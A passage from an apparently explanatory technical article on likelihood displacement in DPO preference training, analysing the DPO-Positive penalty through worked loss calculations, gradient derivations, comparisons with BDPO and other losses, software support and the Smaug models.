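The single-token runs show that the preferred response can lose probability even when the two responses share no wording. The percentile test shows that in natural data, the pairs closest in wording are not the first to fall. Neither result contradicts the narrower claim that near-identical pairs cause a fall, which Razin and colleagues accept. They write that Pal and colleagues showed in controlled settings that a small edit distance can lead to displacement, and they object only to using edit distance as a guide in more general settings. They also present their theory as a formal version of an intuition they attribute to Pal and colleagues, among others, that similar responses are responsible for displacement.

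Much of the gap between these two claims comes from the data. Two models that answer the same UltraFeedback prompt independently rarely produce texts that differ by only one digit. The subset with the lowest edit distance held about a tenth of the 5,000 sampled pairs, so most of those pairs were probably more similar than usual but not nearly identical.

Such a subset might reveal little, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 pairs are near-copies whose preferred response always loses 5 in log-probability. Among the remaining pairs, one in ten also loses 5, and the rest gain 2. The closest 512 pairs would include all 50 near-copies and about 46 other losers, but their average would still rise by about 0.7, compared with about 1.3 for a typical subset. Noise could easily hide that difference, even though every near-copy fell. Edit distance would also be a bad predictor overall,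 because only 9% of the pairs that lost probability would be near-copies.

By contrast, the GPT-2 test by Yuan and colleagues, which used constructed data, suggests that near-identical pairs can be enough to cause a fall, at least when the model is small, the answers are very short, and shared words follow the words that differ.

Edit distance seems to matter when preference pairs are built by planting errors in correct answers. For an ordinary preference dataset, the average edit distance, whether low or high, is a poor guide to whether DPO will lower the probability of the preferred responses.

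### Similarity in later work

Researchers still blame similar pairs, but they measure similarity in different ways, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) points out. *DPO-Shift* (2025) names similarity in meaning as an important cause of displacement, citing Pal and colleagues and Razin and colleagues. *ComPO* (2025) compares the log-likelihoods of the two responses, a measure it describes as weaker than CHES but easier to compute. These papers agree less than they seem to, because the same pair can count as similar by one metric and dissimilar by another.

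It is also unclear whether removing similar pairs improves the trained model. Razin and colleagues left open whether filtering by CHES helps with general instruction-following. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) tested this on UltraFeedback with Llama-3-8B. Keeping 90% of the pairs gave scores of 8.13 and 13.91 on two measures of alignment performance, and keeping 50% gave 6.16 and 11.93. Stricter filtering did worse, perhaps because it discarded useful data along with the harmful pairs. These scores measure the trained model's quality, not the change in the preferred responses' probabilities.

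Similarity is also confounded with response quality. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that performance barely changed when they varied the quality of the rejected responses and held the preferred ones fixed, but rose consistently when they improved the preferred responses and held the rejected ones fixed. They argue that greater contrast within pairs helps mainly because it tends to come with better preferred responses. If a dataset with more distinct pairs trains a better model, the reason may therefore be its better preferred responses rather than reduced displacement.

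Other pairs in the dataset may also cause much of the fall. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response, lowered that of the rejected one and left other responses almost unchanged. After training on many pairs, however, a large number of preferred responses had become less likely. The paper attributes this to correlations in meaning between responses, which can turn the combined gradient in an unintended direction.

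Razin and colleagues derive a similar effect for single-token responses. Training on one prompt can lower the probability of the preferred answer to another if the same token is the rejected answer to the first. This can also happen without such a contradiction. If one prompt's pair prefers "Sure" to "Perhaps", and the model also gives "Sure" the higher probability of the two on a second prompt, training on the first tends to shift probability on the second from its own preferred answer to "Sure". This requires the hidden embeddings of the two prompts to have a positive inner product, which they always did in the dataset of statements about ends and means. To the extent that such interference causes the fall, neither edit distance nor CHES can fully predict it, because both are computed from one pair at a time.

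## How the penalty works

DPO-Positive subtracts its penalty from a − b, the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected responses, before β scales it. The loss on one pair is

L = −log σ(β[a − b − λ·max(0, −a)]).

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) restates Pal and colleagues' method in this form and compares it with DPO and with the paper's own loss. The new term, max(0, −a), is a hinge penalty with weight λ. It is zero when a is at least 0 and grows linearly as a falls below 0.

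### One pair, step by step

Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, publishes training code that computes the loss in a few lines. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −250 and the rejected one −260. After some training, the policy gives them −251 and −270. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Subtract the reference model's values from the policy's. This gives a = −1 and b = −10.
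2. Take the difference, a − b = 9.
3. Compute the penalty. Since −a = 1, max(0, −a) is 1, and multiplying by λ gives 5.
4. Subtract the penalty from the difference and multiply by β. The margin is 0.1 × (9 − 5) = 0.4.
5. Take −log σ(0.4), which is 0.513.

DPO skips the third step, so its margin is 0.9 and its loss 0.341.

Cerebras's code applies the penalty to each pair separately and then averages the losses, so a large gain on one preferred response cannot cancel the penalty on another. Many pairs in a batch may incur a penalty even when the batch's average log-ratio is positive.

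### Above and below the reference model

When a is zero or more, the penalty vanishes and the loss is exactly the DPO loss. When a is negative, max(0, −a) equals −a, and the expression in square brackets becomes a − b + λa. The margin is then

β[(1 + λ)a − b].

When the preferred response's probability is below the reference model's, DPOP weights its log-probability 1 + λ times as heavily as the rejected response's, or six times as heavily with λ = 5. If an update lowers the preferred response's log-probability by 1 and the rejected response's by 3, the difference between them grows by 2, so the DPO loss improves. With DPOP's sixfold weight, the difference changes by −6 + 3 = −3, so the loss gets worse. The rejected response's log-probability would have to fall by more than 6 for the DPOP loss to improve.

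The two losses compare as follows for β = 0.1 and λ = 5:

| a (preferred) | b (rejected) | DPO loss | DPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | −10 | 0.263 | 0.263 |
| 0 | −10 | 0.313 | 0.313 |
| −1 | −10 | 0.341 | 0.513 |
| −3 | −10 | 0.403 | 1.171 |
| −10 | −10 | 0.693 | 5.007 |

At a = −3, the preferred response has about a twentieth of the probability it had at the start. The DPO loss is still well below its starting value of 0.693, because the rejected response's probability has fallen much further. The DPOP loss is well above 0.693.

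The break-even point is where the DPOP margin returns to zero. Setting (1 + λ)a − b = 0 gives

a = b/(1 + λ).

For b = −10 and λ = 5, the DPOP loss equals its starting value when a is about −1.67. The loss is lower than at the start of training if the preferred response loses less than a sixth as much log-probability as the rejected one. The DPO loss equals its starting value only when a = b. In the GPT-2 Medium run, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by about a third as much as that of the rejected ones, well above the one-sixth threshold for DPOP.

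DPOP therefore penalises a fall in the preferred response's probability without ruling it out, and the fall it allows before break-even grows as the rejected response loses probability. The penalty does separate outcomes that DPO treats as equal. Of the three policies that shared a DPO loss of 0.049, the first two (a = 15 and a = 0) keep that loss under DPOP, while the third (a = −20, b = −50) has a loss of about 7.

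### The push on each response

A DPO step on one pair moves the parameters along g⁺ − g⁻, the difference between the gradients of the two log-probabilities. Below the reference model, a DPOP step moves them along (1 + λ)g⁺ − g⁻ instead. To first order, the two log-probabilities then change in proportion to:

- (1 + λ)‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ for the preferred response
- (1 + λ)g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² for the rejected response

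The cosine between the two gradients cannot exceed 1, so while the penalty is active, the preferred response's probability can keep falling only if the rejected response's gradient is more than 1 + λ times as long as the preferred response's. With λ = 5, it must be more than six times as long, whereas under DPO a gradient 30% longer can be enough.

The stronger push has a side effect on pairs whose gradients point in similar directions. Take the earlier example of a preferred gradient of length 1, a rejected gradient of length 1.3 and a cosine of 0.9, in units of the step size:

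| Position of the preferred response | Change in preferred | Change in rejected | Change in a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the reference model (same as DPO) | −0.17 | −0.52 | +0.35 |
| Below the reference model, λ = 5 | +4.83 | +5.33 | −0.50 |

The penalised step raises the probability of both responses, but it raises the rejected one more. The unweighted gap between them therefore shrinks, yet the DPOP loss improves because the preferred response's gain counts six times. Once the preferred response is back above the reference model, ordinary DPO steps resume and lower both probabilities again. If the gradients stayed fixed, one penalised step for about every 28 ordinary ones would keep the preferred response's probability steady, while the rejected one's would still fall overall. Gradients change during training, so this is only a rough picture of how the penalty might act when the two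 responses are nearly identical.

When the penalty is active, DPOP pushes the preferred response up 1 + λ times as strongly as it pushes the rejected one down. The upward push exceeds DPO's at the same a and b by an even larger factor, because both losses scale the whole step by β(1 − σ(m)), where m is the margin, and the penalty lowers m. At a = −3 and b = −10, the factor 1 − σ(m) is 0.33 under DPO and 0.69 under DPOP. The preferred response therefore gets about 12.5 times the upward push it gets under DPO, and the rejected response gets about twice the downward push. Penalised pairs also make up a larger share of each batch's update.

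### The first step of training

Every pair begins training at a = 0, the kink in the hinge, where the slope of the loss is different on each side. A small increase in a lowers the loss at a rate of 0.05 per unit, while a small decrease raises it at 0.30 per unit.

The gradient at the boundary depends on the software's convention. Cerebras computes the hinge with PyTorch's clamp function, which passes the gradient through when its input is exactly on the boundary. The first step pushes the preferred response's probability up with the full weight of 6, even though the penalty is still zero. If the same hinge were written with PyTorch's relu function, which blocks the gradient at zero, the first step would be an ordinary DPO step, and the penalty could act only after a preferred response's probability had fallen.

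The choice probably matters little. Training runs often begin with a very small learning rate, and rounding errors can put *a* slightly above or below zero. After the first update, most pairs will lie clearly on one side of the kink. Because a batch combines many pairs, updates for the other pairs can push a preferred response's probability below the threshold even if its own pair would have raised it.

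### Inside or outside the sigmoid

Pal and colleagues could have left the DPO loss alone and added a hinge to it:

L = −log σ(β(a − b)) + μ·max(0, −a),

with a weight μ of its own. This loss also penalises the preferred response only when it falls below the reference model, but it behaves differently late in training.

The penalty's gradient shrinks as the margin grows because the log-sigmoid flattens. For a loss closely related to DPO, *ξ-DPO* (2026) derives the gradient with respect to the gap between the two responses as β(1 − σ(z)), where z is that loss's margin. The same rule applies to DPOP. Its penalty is part of the margin m, so the penalty's gradient is βλ(1 − σ(m)) and shrinks along with the rest of the step. A hinge outside the sigmoid has a constant slope of μ.

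Suppose the preferred response stays at a = −1 while the rejected response keeps falling. With β = 0.1, λ = 5 and μ = 0.25, the two penalties push equally hard when the DPOP margin is zero:

| b (rejected) | DPOP margin | Push from the penalty inside | Push from the hinge outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| −10 | 0.4 | 0.201 | 0.250 |
| −30 | 2.4 | 0.042 | 0.250 |
| −50 | 4.4 | 0.006 | 0.250 |

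In the last row, the preferred response has only 37% of its original probability, but the DPOP loss barely pushes it back up. The rejected response's probability has fallen so far that the margin is already large, so the pair contributes little to training. The outside hinge would keep pushing a up until it returned to zero.

Placing the penalty inside the sigmoid also has advantages. The gradient it adds to the preferred response's log-probability can never exceed βλ, which is 0.5 here. While the penalty is active, the total gradient for the preferred response also stays 1 + λ times as large as the gradient for the rejected one. With the hinge outside, the DPO gradient fades once the model separates a pair well, but the hinge's gradient does not, so a small shortfall could keep that pair influencing updates. This would be useful if the shortfall did real damage, but not if the lost probability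 had gone to an equally good answer.

Another common remedy is to add a log-likelihood term on the preferred response. This term is always active, and Cho and colleagues calculate that, with a weight of 1 and β = 0.1, it pushes up that response's probability at least ten times as hard as DPO does.

*ξ-DPO* points out that a higher β strengthens the updates for pairs with a negative gap but makes the gradient decay faster for pairs with a large positive one. Similarly, raising β strengthens the DPOP penalty when the bracket is negative but can almost remove it when the bracket is large and positive. At a = −1 and b = −4, where the bracket is −2, raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the penalty's push from 0.27 to 1.83. At a = −1 and b = −30, where the bracket is 24, the same change cuts the push from 0.042 to about 0.000015.

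### Choosing λ

*Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) reports that Pal and colleagues set λ to whole numbers from 5 to 500. Cho and colleagues use 5, a setting they attribute to Pal and colleagues, and Cerebras also defaults to 5. At least one other training program defaults to 50.

These values have very different effects. In the table below, β is 0.1 and the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 10, making the response about 22,000 times less likely. The third column gives the share of its original probability that the preferred response still has at the break-even point. The fourth gives the loss when the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 1.

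| λ | Break-even a | Share of probability left | Loss at a = −1 | Largest possible push on preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPO) | −10 | 0.005% | 0.341 | 0.1 |
| 5 | −1.67 | 19% | 0.513 | 0.6 |
| 50 | −0.20 | 82% | 4.12 | 5.1 |
| 500 | −0.02 | 98% | 49.1 | 50.1 |

At λ = 5, the model can still lower the loss while making the preferred response considerably less likely. At λ = 500, it can reduce that response's probability only slightly, so the threshold acts almost as a hard limit.

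With a high penalty weight, a penalised pair can push up the probability of its preferred response hundreds of times as strongly as an unpenalised pair pushes on either of its responses. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale the steps, so the overall update doesn't grow in proportion, but the penalised pairs would still largely determine its direction. Training would then look much like supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses whose probability had fallen below the reference model's, with little contrast left between good and bad answers. A weight of 5 gives the rejected response more influence but allows larger falls in the preferred response's probability.

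In their comparison, Cho and colleagues chose the best learning rate and number of epochs for each method but kept λ at 5, the lowest value in the range that Richardson and colleagues report.

Richardson and colleagues offer another way to read λ. They translate preference losses into logical formulas, and for DPOP they first drop the max and set λ = 1. This squares the preferred response's probability ratio, π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x), so its logarithm counts twice. For a general λ, the ratio is raised to the power 1 + λ, or the sixth power when λ = 5. They conclude that DPOP keeps DPO's logical structure and amplifies the preferred response's score.

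However, the simplification leaves out the max, so the extra weight would also apply when the preferred response is above the reference model. The loss would then keep favouring steps that raise the probability of both responses long after the preferred one had recovered. Richardson and colleagues note that they can restore the hinge by setting the extra copy of the ratio to 1 whenever the preferred response is above the reference model.

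### Why length matters

Both log-ratios are sums over all the tokens in a response, and Richardson and colleagues list DPOP among the losses that do not divide by length. A response's length affects how large the penalty becomes but not when it applies, because dividing the preferred response's log-ratio by a positive number cannot change its sign.

Suppose every token of a preferred response loses 0.01 in log-probability, or about 1% of its probability. A response of 100 tokens then has a = −1, and one of 1,000 tokens has a = −10. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, the penalty reduces the margin by 0.5 for the short response and by 5 for the long one. A long response can therefore incur a heavy penalty even if no single token has changed much, whereas the same penalty on a short response can reflect a large drop in the probability of a key word.

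Differences in length within a pair matter even more. In every row of the next table, each preferred token loses 0.01 and each rejected token loses 0.1. Only the lengths differ.

| Preferred tokens | Rejected tokens | a | b | DPO loss | DPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | −4 | −10 | 0.437 | 1.620 |
| 100 | 400 | −1 | −40 | 0.020 | 0.033 |

The first pair is past its break-even point and is strongly corrected. The second now contributes almost nothing to training, although the per-token changes are the same in both pairs. DPO also depends on length in this way, but λ magnifies the effect by multiplying the preferred response's total. Preferred responses that are much longer than the rejected ones should therefore receive the largest penalties. When the two responses are near-copies of the same length, this imbalance disappears and length affects only the overall scale.

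Averaging the log-ratios over tokens would give both rows the same loss. It would also make the log-ratios hundreds of times smaller, so β would have to be much larger for them to affect the loss noticeably. If the log-ratios are summed instead, a λ that works on short arithmetic answers may have quite a different effect on long conversational ones.

### Cost and software

DPOP needs no extra pass through either model. DPO already computes four log-probabilities for each pair, two from the policy and two from the reference model, and the penalty reuses the two for the preferred response. The extra work is a subtraction, a comparison with zero and a multiplication.

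Cho and colleagues timed DPO and DPOP on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter model, using four RTX 3090 graphics cards. Three epochs on UltraFeedback took 6 hours 10 minutes with either loss. One epoch on UltraInteract, a larger reasoning dataset, took 3 hours 53 minutes with DPO and 3 hours 54 minutes with DPOP.

They had to write the loss themselves because TRL, a widely used open-source training library, did not include it. TRL still appears to lack it. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the library's documentation page from when version 1.10.0 was the latest stable release, lists 15 loss types, and DPOP is not among them. The loss named "hinge" applies a hinge to the difference between the two responses and does not check whether the preferred response's probability has fallen below its probability under the reference model.

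TRL has no DPOP setting, but it lets users combine the DPO loss with a supervised term on the preferred responses. The *DPO Loss* documentation for Twinkle, another training library, describes a similar option and has no DPOP setting either. Neither option reproduces DPOP, because the supervised term stays active even when the preferred response's probability is above the reference model's.

Cerebras includes the loss in its Model Zoo under the name "dpop". Its code also has a reference-free mode, which removes the reference model from the DPO difference. If a user turned on both settings, the penalty would still use the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response, which it needs as a threshold.

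TRL users can add DPOP by changing only the loss calculation. The trainer can compute the reference model's log-probabilities before training starts, and DPOP could use those stored values. The trainer also logs the average of βa for the preferred responses as "rewards/chosen". A negative average means that at least some preferred responses have fallen below the reference model. A positive average does not rule this out, so checking whether the penalty would be active requires the values for individual pairs.

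## What the penalty does not prevent

DPO-Positive penalises lowering the preferred response's probability below the reference model's, but it sets no minimum for that probability. When the probability is below the reference model's, the margin is β[(1 + λ)a − b], where a and b are the log-ratios of the policy's probability to the reference model's for the preferred and rejected responses. At any fixed a, however negative, the margin grows without limit as b falls, so the loss approaches zero as the rejected response's probability approaches zero.

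With λ = 5, the preferred response's probability ratio counts to the sixth power. If that probability halves, the loss returns to its earlier value once the rejected response becomes 2⁶ = 64 times less likely. Under DPO, a factor of 2 is enough. The probabilities of whole responses change by far more than a factor of 64. In Sasaki and Sato's GPT-2 Medium run, the average rejected response became less probable by a factor of about 10⁷⁷, which would offset about 43 halvings of the preferred response's probability under DPOP.

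### Policies with zero loss

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, worked out which policies minimise the DPO loss in a simple setting, where no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a separate parameter for every response. A policy is optimal in this setting exactly when it gives every rejected response zero probability and every preferred response a probability above zero, however small. An optimal policy can therefore put nearly all its probability on text that appears in no pair. Changing β affects how fast training approaches an optimal policy, but not which policies are optimal.

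The same argument covers DPOP. If the preferred response has any positive probability, a is finite, and so is the penalty λ·max(0, −a). A finite penalty cannot offset the infinite margin from a rejected response with zero probability, so the two losses have the same minimisers in this setting for every λ. Cho and colleagues also point out that a policy has zero loss under DPOP if it gives the rejected response zero probability and the preferred response any positive probability.

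The penalty changes how both probabilities can approach zero together, but does not prevent it. *C2-DPO* (2025) attributes the collapse under DPO-style losses to the optimum on a pair imposing only one equation on two unknown probabilities. The solutions form a straight line that ends where both probabilities are zero. Under DPOP, the sixth power bends this line below the reference level, so the rejected response's probability must fall much faster than the preferred one's, but the curve still ends with both at zero.

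Knowing which policies minimise the loss isn't enough to predict where training will end up, though. If every possible response had its own score, each DPO step on a pair would raise the preferred response's probability, as it does for "56" in the pens example, so the penalty would never apply. Gradient descent from the reference model would not reach the bad policies, even though they would still have zero loss. In a real network, shared parameters can move training towards them.

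### Near the reference level

In the earlier example, the pair's gradients have lengths 1 and 1.3 and a cosine of 0.9. With λ = 5, ordinary steps lower the preferred response's probability and penalised steps raise it, so training keeps that probability near the reference model's (a = 0).

The preferred gradient has weight 1 in an ordinary step and 6 in a penalised one, with average weight w. The preferred log-probability stays level on average when w‖g⁺‖² = g⁺·g⁻. This gives w = 1.17, which matches the earlier ratio of one penalised step to about 28 ordinary ones. The rejected log-probability then changes by an average of 1.17 × 1.17 − 1.69 = −0.32 per step, because the average step moves against the part of the rejected gradient that is perpendicular to the preferred gradient.

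The cost of holding the preferred response steady depends on how similar the gradients are. The table gives average changes per step, in units of the step size:

| Cosine | Loss | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | DPO | −0.17 | −0.52 | +0.35 |
| 0.90 | DPOP | 0 | −0.32 | +0.32 |
| 0.99 | DPO | −0.29 | −0.40 | +0.12 |
| 0.99 | DPOP | 0 | −0.03 | +0.03 |

When the gradients of the two responses have a cosine of 0.9, DPOP separates the responses almost as fast as DPO. At 0.99, it is less than a third as fast, because removing the shared direction leaves little of the rejected gradient. In both cases, the preferred response's probability does not rise, and the margin grows only because the rejected response's probability falls.

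This first-order derivation assumes one pair, fixed gradients and very small steps. It applies only if w lies between 1 and 1 + λ. Below 1, the preferred response's probability rises even without the penalty, and above 1 + λ, it falls despite the penalty. With larger steps, the probability would jump after each penalised step and fall gradually over the unpenalised steps that follow, staying slightly above the reference level most of the time. A higher learning rate would make the jumps larger.

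The penalty depends only on the preferred response's log-probability summed over all its tokens, so individual tokens can become less likely without triggering it. In the earlier example of preferred-token erosion, the correct label became less likely while the response as a whole became slightly more likely, so DPOP would apply no penalty.

### Does the penalty matter only near zero?

Cho and colleagues map several losses for a reference model that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The DPO loss is lowest wherever the rejected response's probability is close to zero, regardless of the preferred response's probability. The DPOP loss is identical when the preferred response's probability is above 0.4 and higher when it is below. It is still lowest where the rejected response's probability is close to zero.

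The same reference probabilities give these losses for β = 0.1 and λ = 5:

| Preferred | Rejected | DPO loss | DPOP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.653 | 0.653 |
| 0.4 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.275 | 0.275 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.728 | 0.923 |
| 0.2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.292 | 0.392 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻²⁰ | 0.018 | 0.109 |

Raising the preferred response from 0.4 to 0.9 barely lowers either loss, because a can never exceed log(1/0.4), or about 0.92, while b can fall without limit. Cho and colleagues attribute the dominance of the rejected response to this asymmetry in the logarithm, which the penalty does not correct. In the last row, the preferred response has lost 97.5% of its probability, yet the DPOP loss is less than a sixth of its starting value.

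They also argue that the penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred response's probability approaches zero. This is harder to accept, because a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 gives a = −0.69, and the penalty then lowers the margin by 0.1 × 5 × 0.69 = 0.35. That is nearly four times the most the preferred response could add to the margin if its probability rose instead. Each halving lowers the margin by the same 0.35, whether the probability starts at 0.4 or 0.0004.

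The impression probably comes from the scale of the maps, which show probabilities rather than their logarithms. A fall of one percentage point from 0.40 reduces the margin by about 0.013, while the same fall from 0.02 reduces it by 0.35. On such a map, the extra loss seems to be concentrated at the edge.

"Near zero" is not a useful boundary for the probability of a whole response. After the first epoch of Sasaki and Sato's run, the average log-probability of the preferred responses was −247.2, or a probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁷. If the log-probability of such a response then fell by another 61.1, as the average did, the DPOP penalty would lower the margin by about 31. To offset both the fall and the penalty, the rejected response's log-probability would have to fall by 367, about twice the fall of 178 in that run. The penalty can therefore strongly affect the course of training even though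 it leaves the set of zero-loss policies unchanged.

### Four prompts and a small network

Cho and colleagues built a toy task to see where each loss leads after long enough training. The task had four prompts, with four possible responses to each. For every prompt, they picked one preferred and one rejected response at random and left the other two out of the data. The reference model was a randomly initialised network with two layers of 32 units.

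DPO lowered the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses. Under DPOP, the rejected response's probability went to zero while the preferred response's probability changed little, and for one prompt it ended almost exactly where it began. The first-order derivation predicts this when the penalty holds a response at the reference level.

With only four responses, if the preferred one keeps its probability, any probability the rejected one loses must go to the two unseen responses. If all four began at 0.25 and the rejected one fell to zero, the unseen pair would end with 0.75 between them. Cho and colleagues observed such gains under both DPO and DPOP, most clearly for two of the four prompts. Adding a log-likelihood term to DPO avoided the problem, as did their own method, Bounded-DPO (BDPO).

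The responses in this task are single outputs, so they have no wording in common. If each had an independent score, DPO would have steadily raised the preferred one's probability. The failure must therefore come from the shared hidden layers, where an update for one prompt also changes the predictions for others. Cho and colleagues warn that this setup is extreme and that models may drift further from the reference model than usual.

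### A language model trained for 100 epochs

The same group then trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1% of UltraFeedback, roughly 640 pairs, for 100 epochs. They used β = 0.1, λ = 5 and a learning rate 50 to 100 times as high as in their main experiments. This time the preferred responses gained probability under DPOP:

| Loss | Preferred log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Divergence from the reference |
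|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | fell | fell further | 372 |
| DPO plus log-likelihood | rose towards its maximum | fell sharply | 347 |
| DPOP | rose moderately | fell moderately | 240 |
| BDPO | rose moderately | fell moderately | 177 |

Divergence measures how far the model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference model's. DPOP's divergence is nearly two-thirds of DPO's, although Cho and colleagues describe DPOP as closely aligned with the reference. If these are ordinary Kullback-Leibler divergences over whole responses, in natural-log units, then a response written by the DPOP model is typically about 10¹⁰⁴ times less probable under the reference model than under the DPOP model itself. Keeping the preferred responses at or above their old probability evidently still allows large changes in the probabilities of other responses.

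When asked to solve X² + 3 = 12, the DPO model repeated the same line over and over, and the model trained with the extra log-likelihood term produced a string of meaningless fractions. The DPOP model wrote an orderly solution but subtracted wrongly, got X² = 8 and gave 0.8 as its final answer, with a stated confidence of 95%. The BDPO model found 3 and −3, despite a muddled step. One prompt is little evidence of accuracy, but the DPOP answer shows that a model can avoid DPO's degenerate text and still be wrong.

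Cho and colleagues also tracked the combined probability of the two responses in each pair and found that it declined under DPO. They interpret this as probability moving to unseen responses. In the toy task that shift can be large. In a language model, any two long answers start with almost none of the total probability, so the amount they lose is negligible. The decline matters only if similar answers also lose probability, which Cho and colleagues consider likely but did not measure directly.

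### Why the preferred response rose in only one test

The difference may be partly due to how far the log-probability of a preferred response can rise in each test. A toy response that starts at a probability of 0.25 can gain at most log 4, or 1.39, which adds 0.14 to the margin at β = 0.1. A long answer with a log-probability of −250 could in principle gain 250. But DPO had the same room for improvement in the Qwen run and still lowered the probability of the preferred responses, so the penalty must also have contributed.

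A penalised step works much like supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. The preferred answers in UltraFeedback share features of style and vocabulary, so a step that raises one that has fallen below the reference level probably also raises others that were already above it. The average can then rise even if some responses stay close to a = 0. In the toy task, Cho and colleagues assigned the preferred responses at random, so raising the preferred response for one prompt would not be expected to raise it for another. The high learning rate may also have contributed, since larger steps carry a response further above the threshold each time the penalty applies.

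These explanations are conjectures. Log-ratios for individual pairs would help test them by showing whether most preferred responses became more probable, or a few became much more probable while the rest stayed at the threshold. The Qwen run is closer to ordinary practice than the toy task, but Cho and colleagues ran each configuration only once. Neither test shows what DPOP does with near-identical pairs.

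### A loss with a floor

BDPO removes the incentive to keep lowering the rejected response. Where DPO uses the policy's probability for that response, BDPO uses a mixture with weight s on the policy and 1 − s on the reference model. In terms of log-ratios, the loss is

L = −log σ(β[a − log(s·e^b + 1 − s)]).

As b falls, the inner logarithm levels off at log(1 − s). With s = 0.5, as Cho and colleagues recommend, reducing the rejected response's probability to 0 adds only 0.69 to the bracket. Any further improvement has to come from raising the preferred response's probability. For a single pair, they prove that minimising the loss gives the preferred response a probability of 1 and the rejected one 0.

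They also prove that if training starts at the reference model and the loss falls at every step, the preferred response keeps at least 1 − s times its reference probability. The bracket starts at zero and never drops below it, so a is at least log(s·e^b + 1 − s), which is never less than log(1 − s). With s = 0.5, a preferred response that starts at 0.4 can't fall below 0.2. The same argument for DPOP gives a ≥ b/(1 + λ), a lower bound that falls as the rejected response loses probability.

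BDPO's guarantee is weaker in practice because it holds for a pair only if the loss on that pair keeps falling. Training lowers the average loss over many pairs, so the loss on any one can rise above its starting value. The floor may also be a drawback when the main aim is to suppress a harmful answer, because BDPO soon stops pushing that answer's probability down. At b = −3, the rejected response's log-probability has only about 5% of the weight of the preferred one's, compared with 50% at the start.

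A further benefit that Cho and colleagues mention seems overstated. They warn that DPO and DPOP updates can be unstable, because the gradient of each loss with respect to the rejected response's probability contains a factor of one over that probability and so can grow without limit. But networks compute log-probabilities, and the gradient of either loss with respect to the rejected log-probability never exceeds β.

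*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the divergence measure from which DPO derives its loss, instead of adding a penalty. It calls penalty terms such as DPOP's ad hoc and objects to the extra constant they require. Its own loss, SquaredPO, satisfies a condition that the paper proves necessary but not sufficient for preventing the preferred response's probability from falling. In the paper's experiment with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained on summaries of Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced the fall but did not stop it.

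In that experiment, preferred responses that began to lose probability under DPO rarely recovered, which supports acting early, as DPOP does. Of those that lost probability in the first epoch of DPO training, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three. Under SquaredPO, the figure was 4.21%.

### The penalty as a logical formula

Richardson and colleagues arrive at a similar limit by translating losses into logic. They treat each probability as a statement that a model accepts a response as valid. Write M(y) for "the policy accepts y" and Ref(y) for "the reference model accepts y". With the max removed and λ set to 1, DPOP becomes

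Ref(y⁺) ∧ Ref₂(y⁺) ∧ M(y⁻) → Ref(y⁻) ∧ M(y⁺) ∧ M₂(y⁺),

where ∧ means "and" and → means "implies". Ref₂ and M₂ are copies that stand in for the squared probability ratio. If a copy means the same as its original, stating it twice adds no logical requirement, and without the copies the formula is DPO's.

An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a policy that does not accept the rejected response satisfies the formula whether or not it accepts the preferred one. However, the loss counts only cases in which at least one half of the implication is true. If the policy accepts neither response, the case counts neither for nor against it. This is the logical counterpart of a loss that can approach zero while both probabilities also approach zero.

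Some less constrained losses go further and treat rejecting both responses as a success. Richardson and colleagues call this an unintentional alignment shortcut. When they trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model with one such loss, both probabilities fell towards zero. They tested only losses without a reference model, which excludes DPOP.

A true floor would correspond to a different formula, Ref(y⁺) → M(y⁺), which requires the policy to accept the preferred response whenever the reference model does. Richardson and colleagues derive this formula from ordinary likelihood training with a reference model added, not from DPOP. They suggest it as a loss for others to try, but report no results for it.

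## The Smaug models and their leaderboard scores

Abacus.AI used DPOP to train two models released in early 2024, Smaug-34B and Smaug-72B. Smaug-72B ranked first on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard and was the first open model to average above 80% there. This result is weak evidence that the penalty helps, because Abacus.AI changed the training data as well as the loss, and Smaug-72B's starting model already averaged 78.55%.

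### The starting models

Smaug-72B descends from Qwen-72B, a general language model from Alibaba. The company Moreh trained Qwen-72B with supervised fine-tuning and then ordinary DPO. In the model card for the resulting model, *MoMo-72B-lora-1.8.7-DPO* (MoMo), Moreh lists three training datasets and states that it used no benchmark's training or test set. Abacus.AI then fine-tuned MoMo with DPOP. According to Abacus.AI's model card, *Smaug arrives!*, the data were new preference-pair versions of three public datasets (ARC, HellaSwag and MetaMath) and some unnamed existing datasets.

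If Abacus.AI used the starting model as the reference model, as is usual, the penalty for Smaug-72B applied only when the probability of a preferred response fell below the probability MoMo gave it. This threshold was unusual because Moreh had already trained MoMo with DPO, so the penalty did not cover any probability that good answers had lost during that earlier training.

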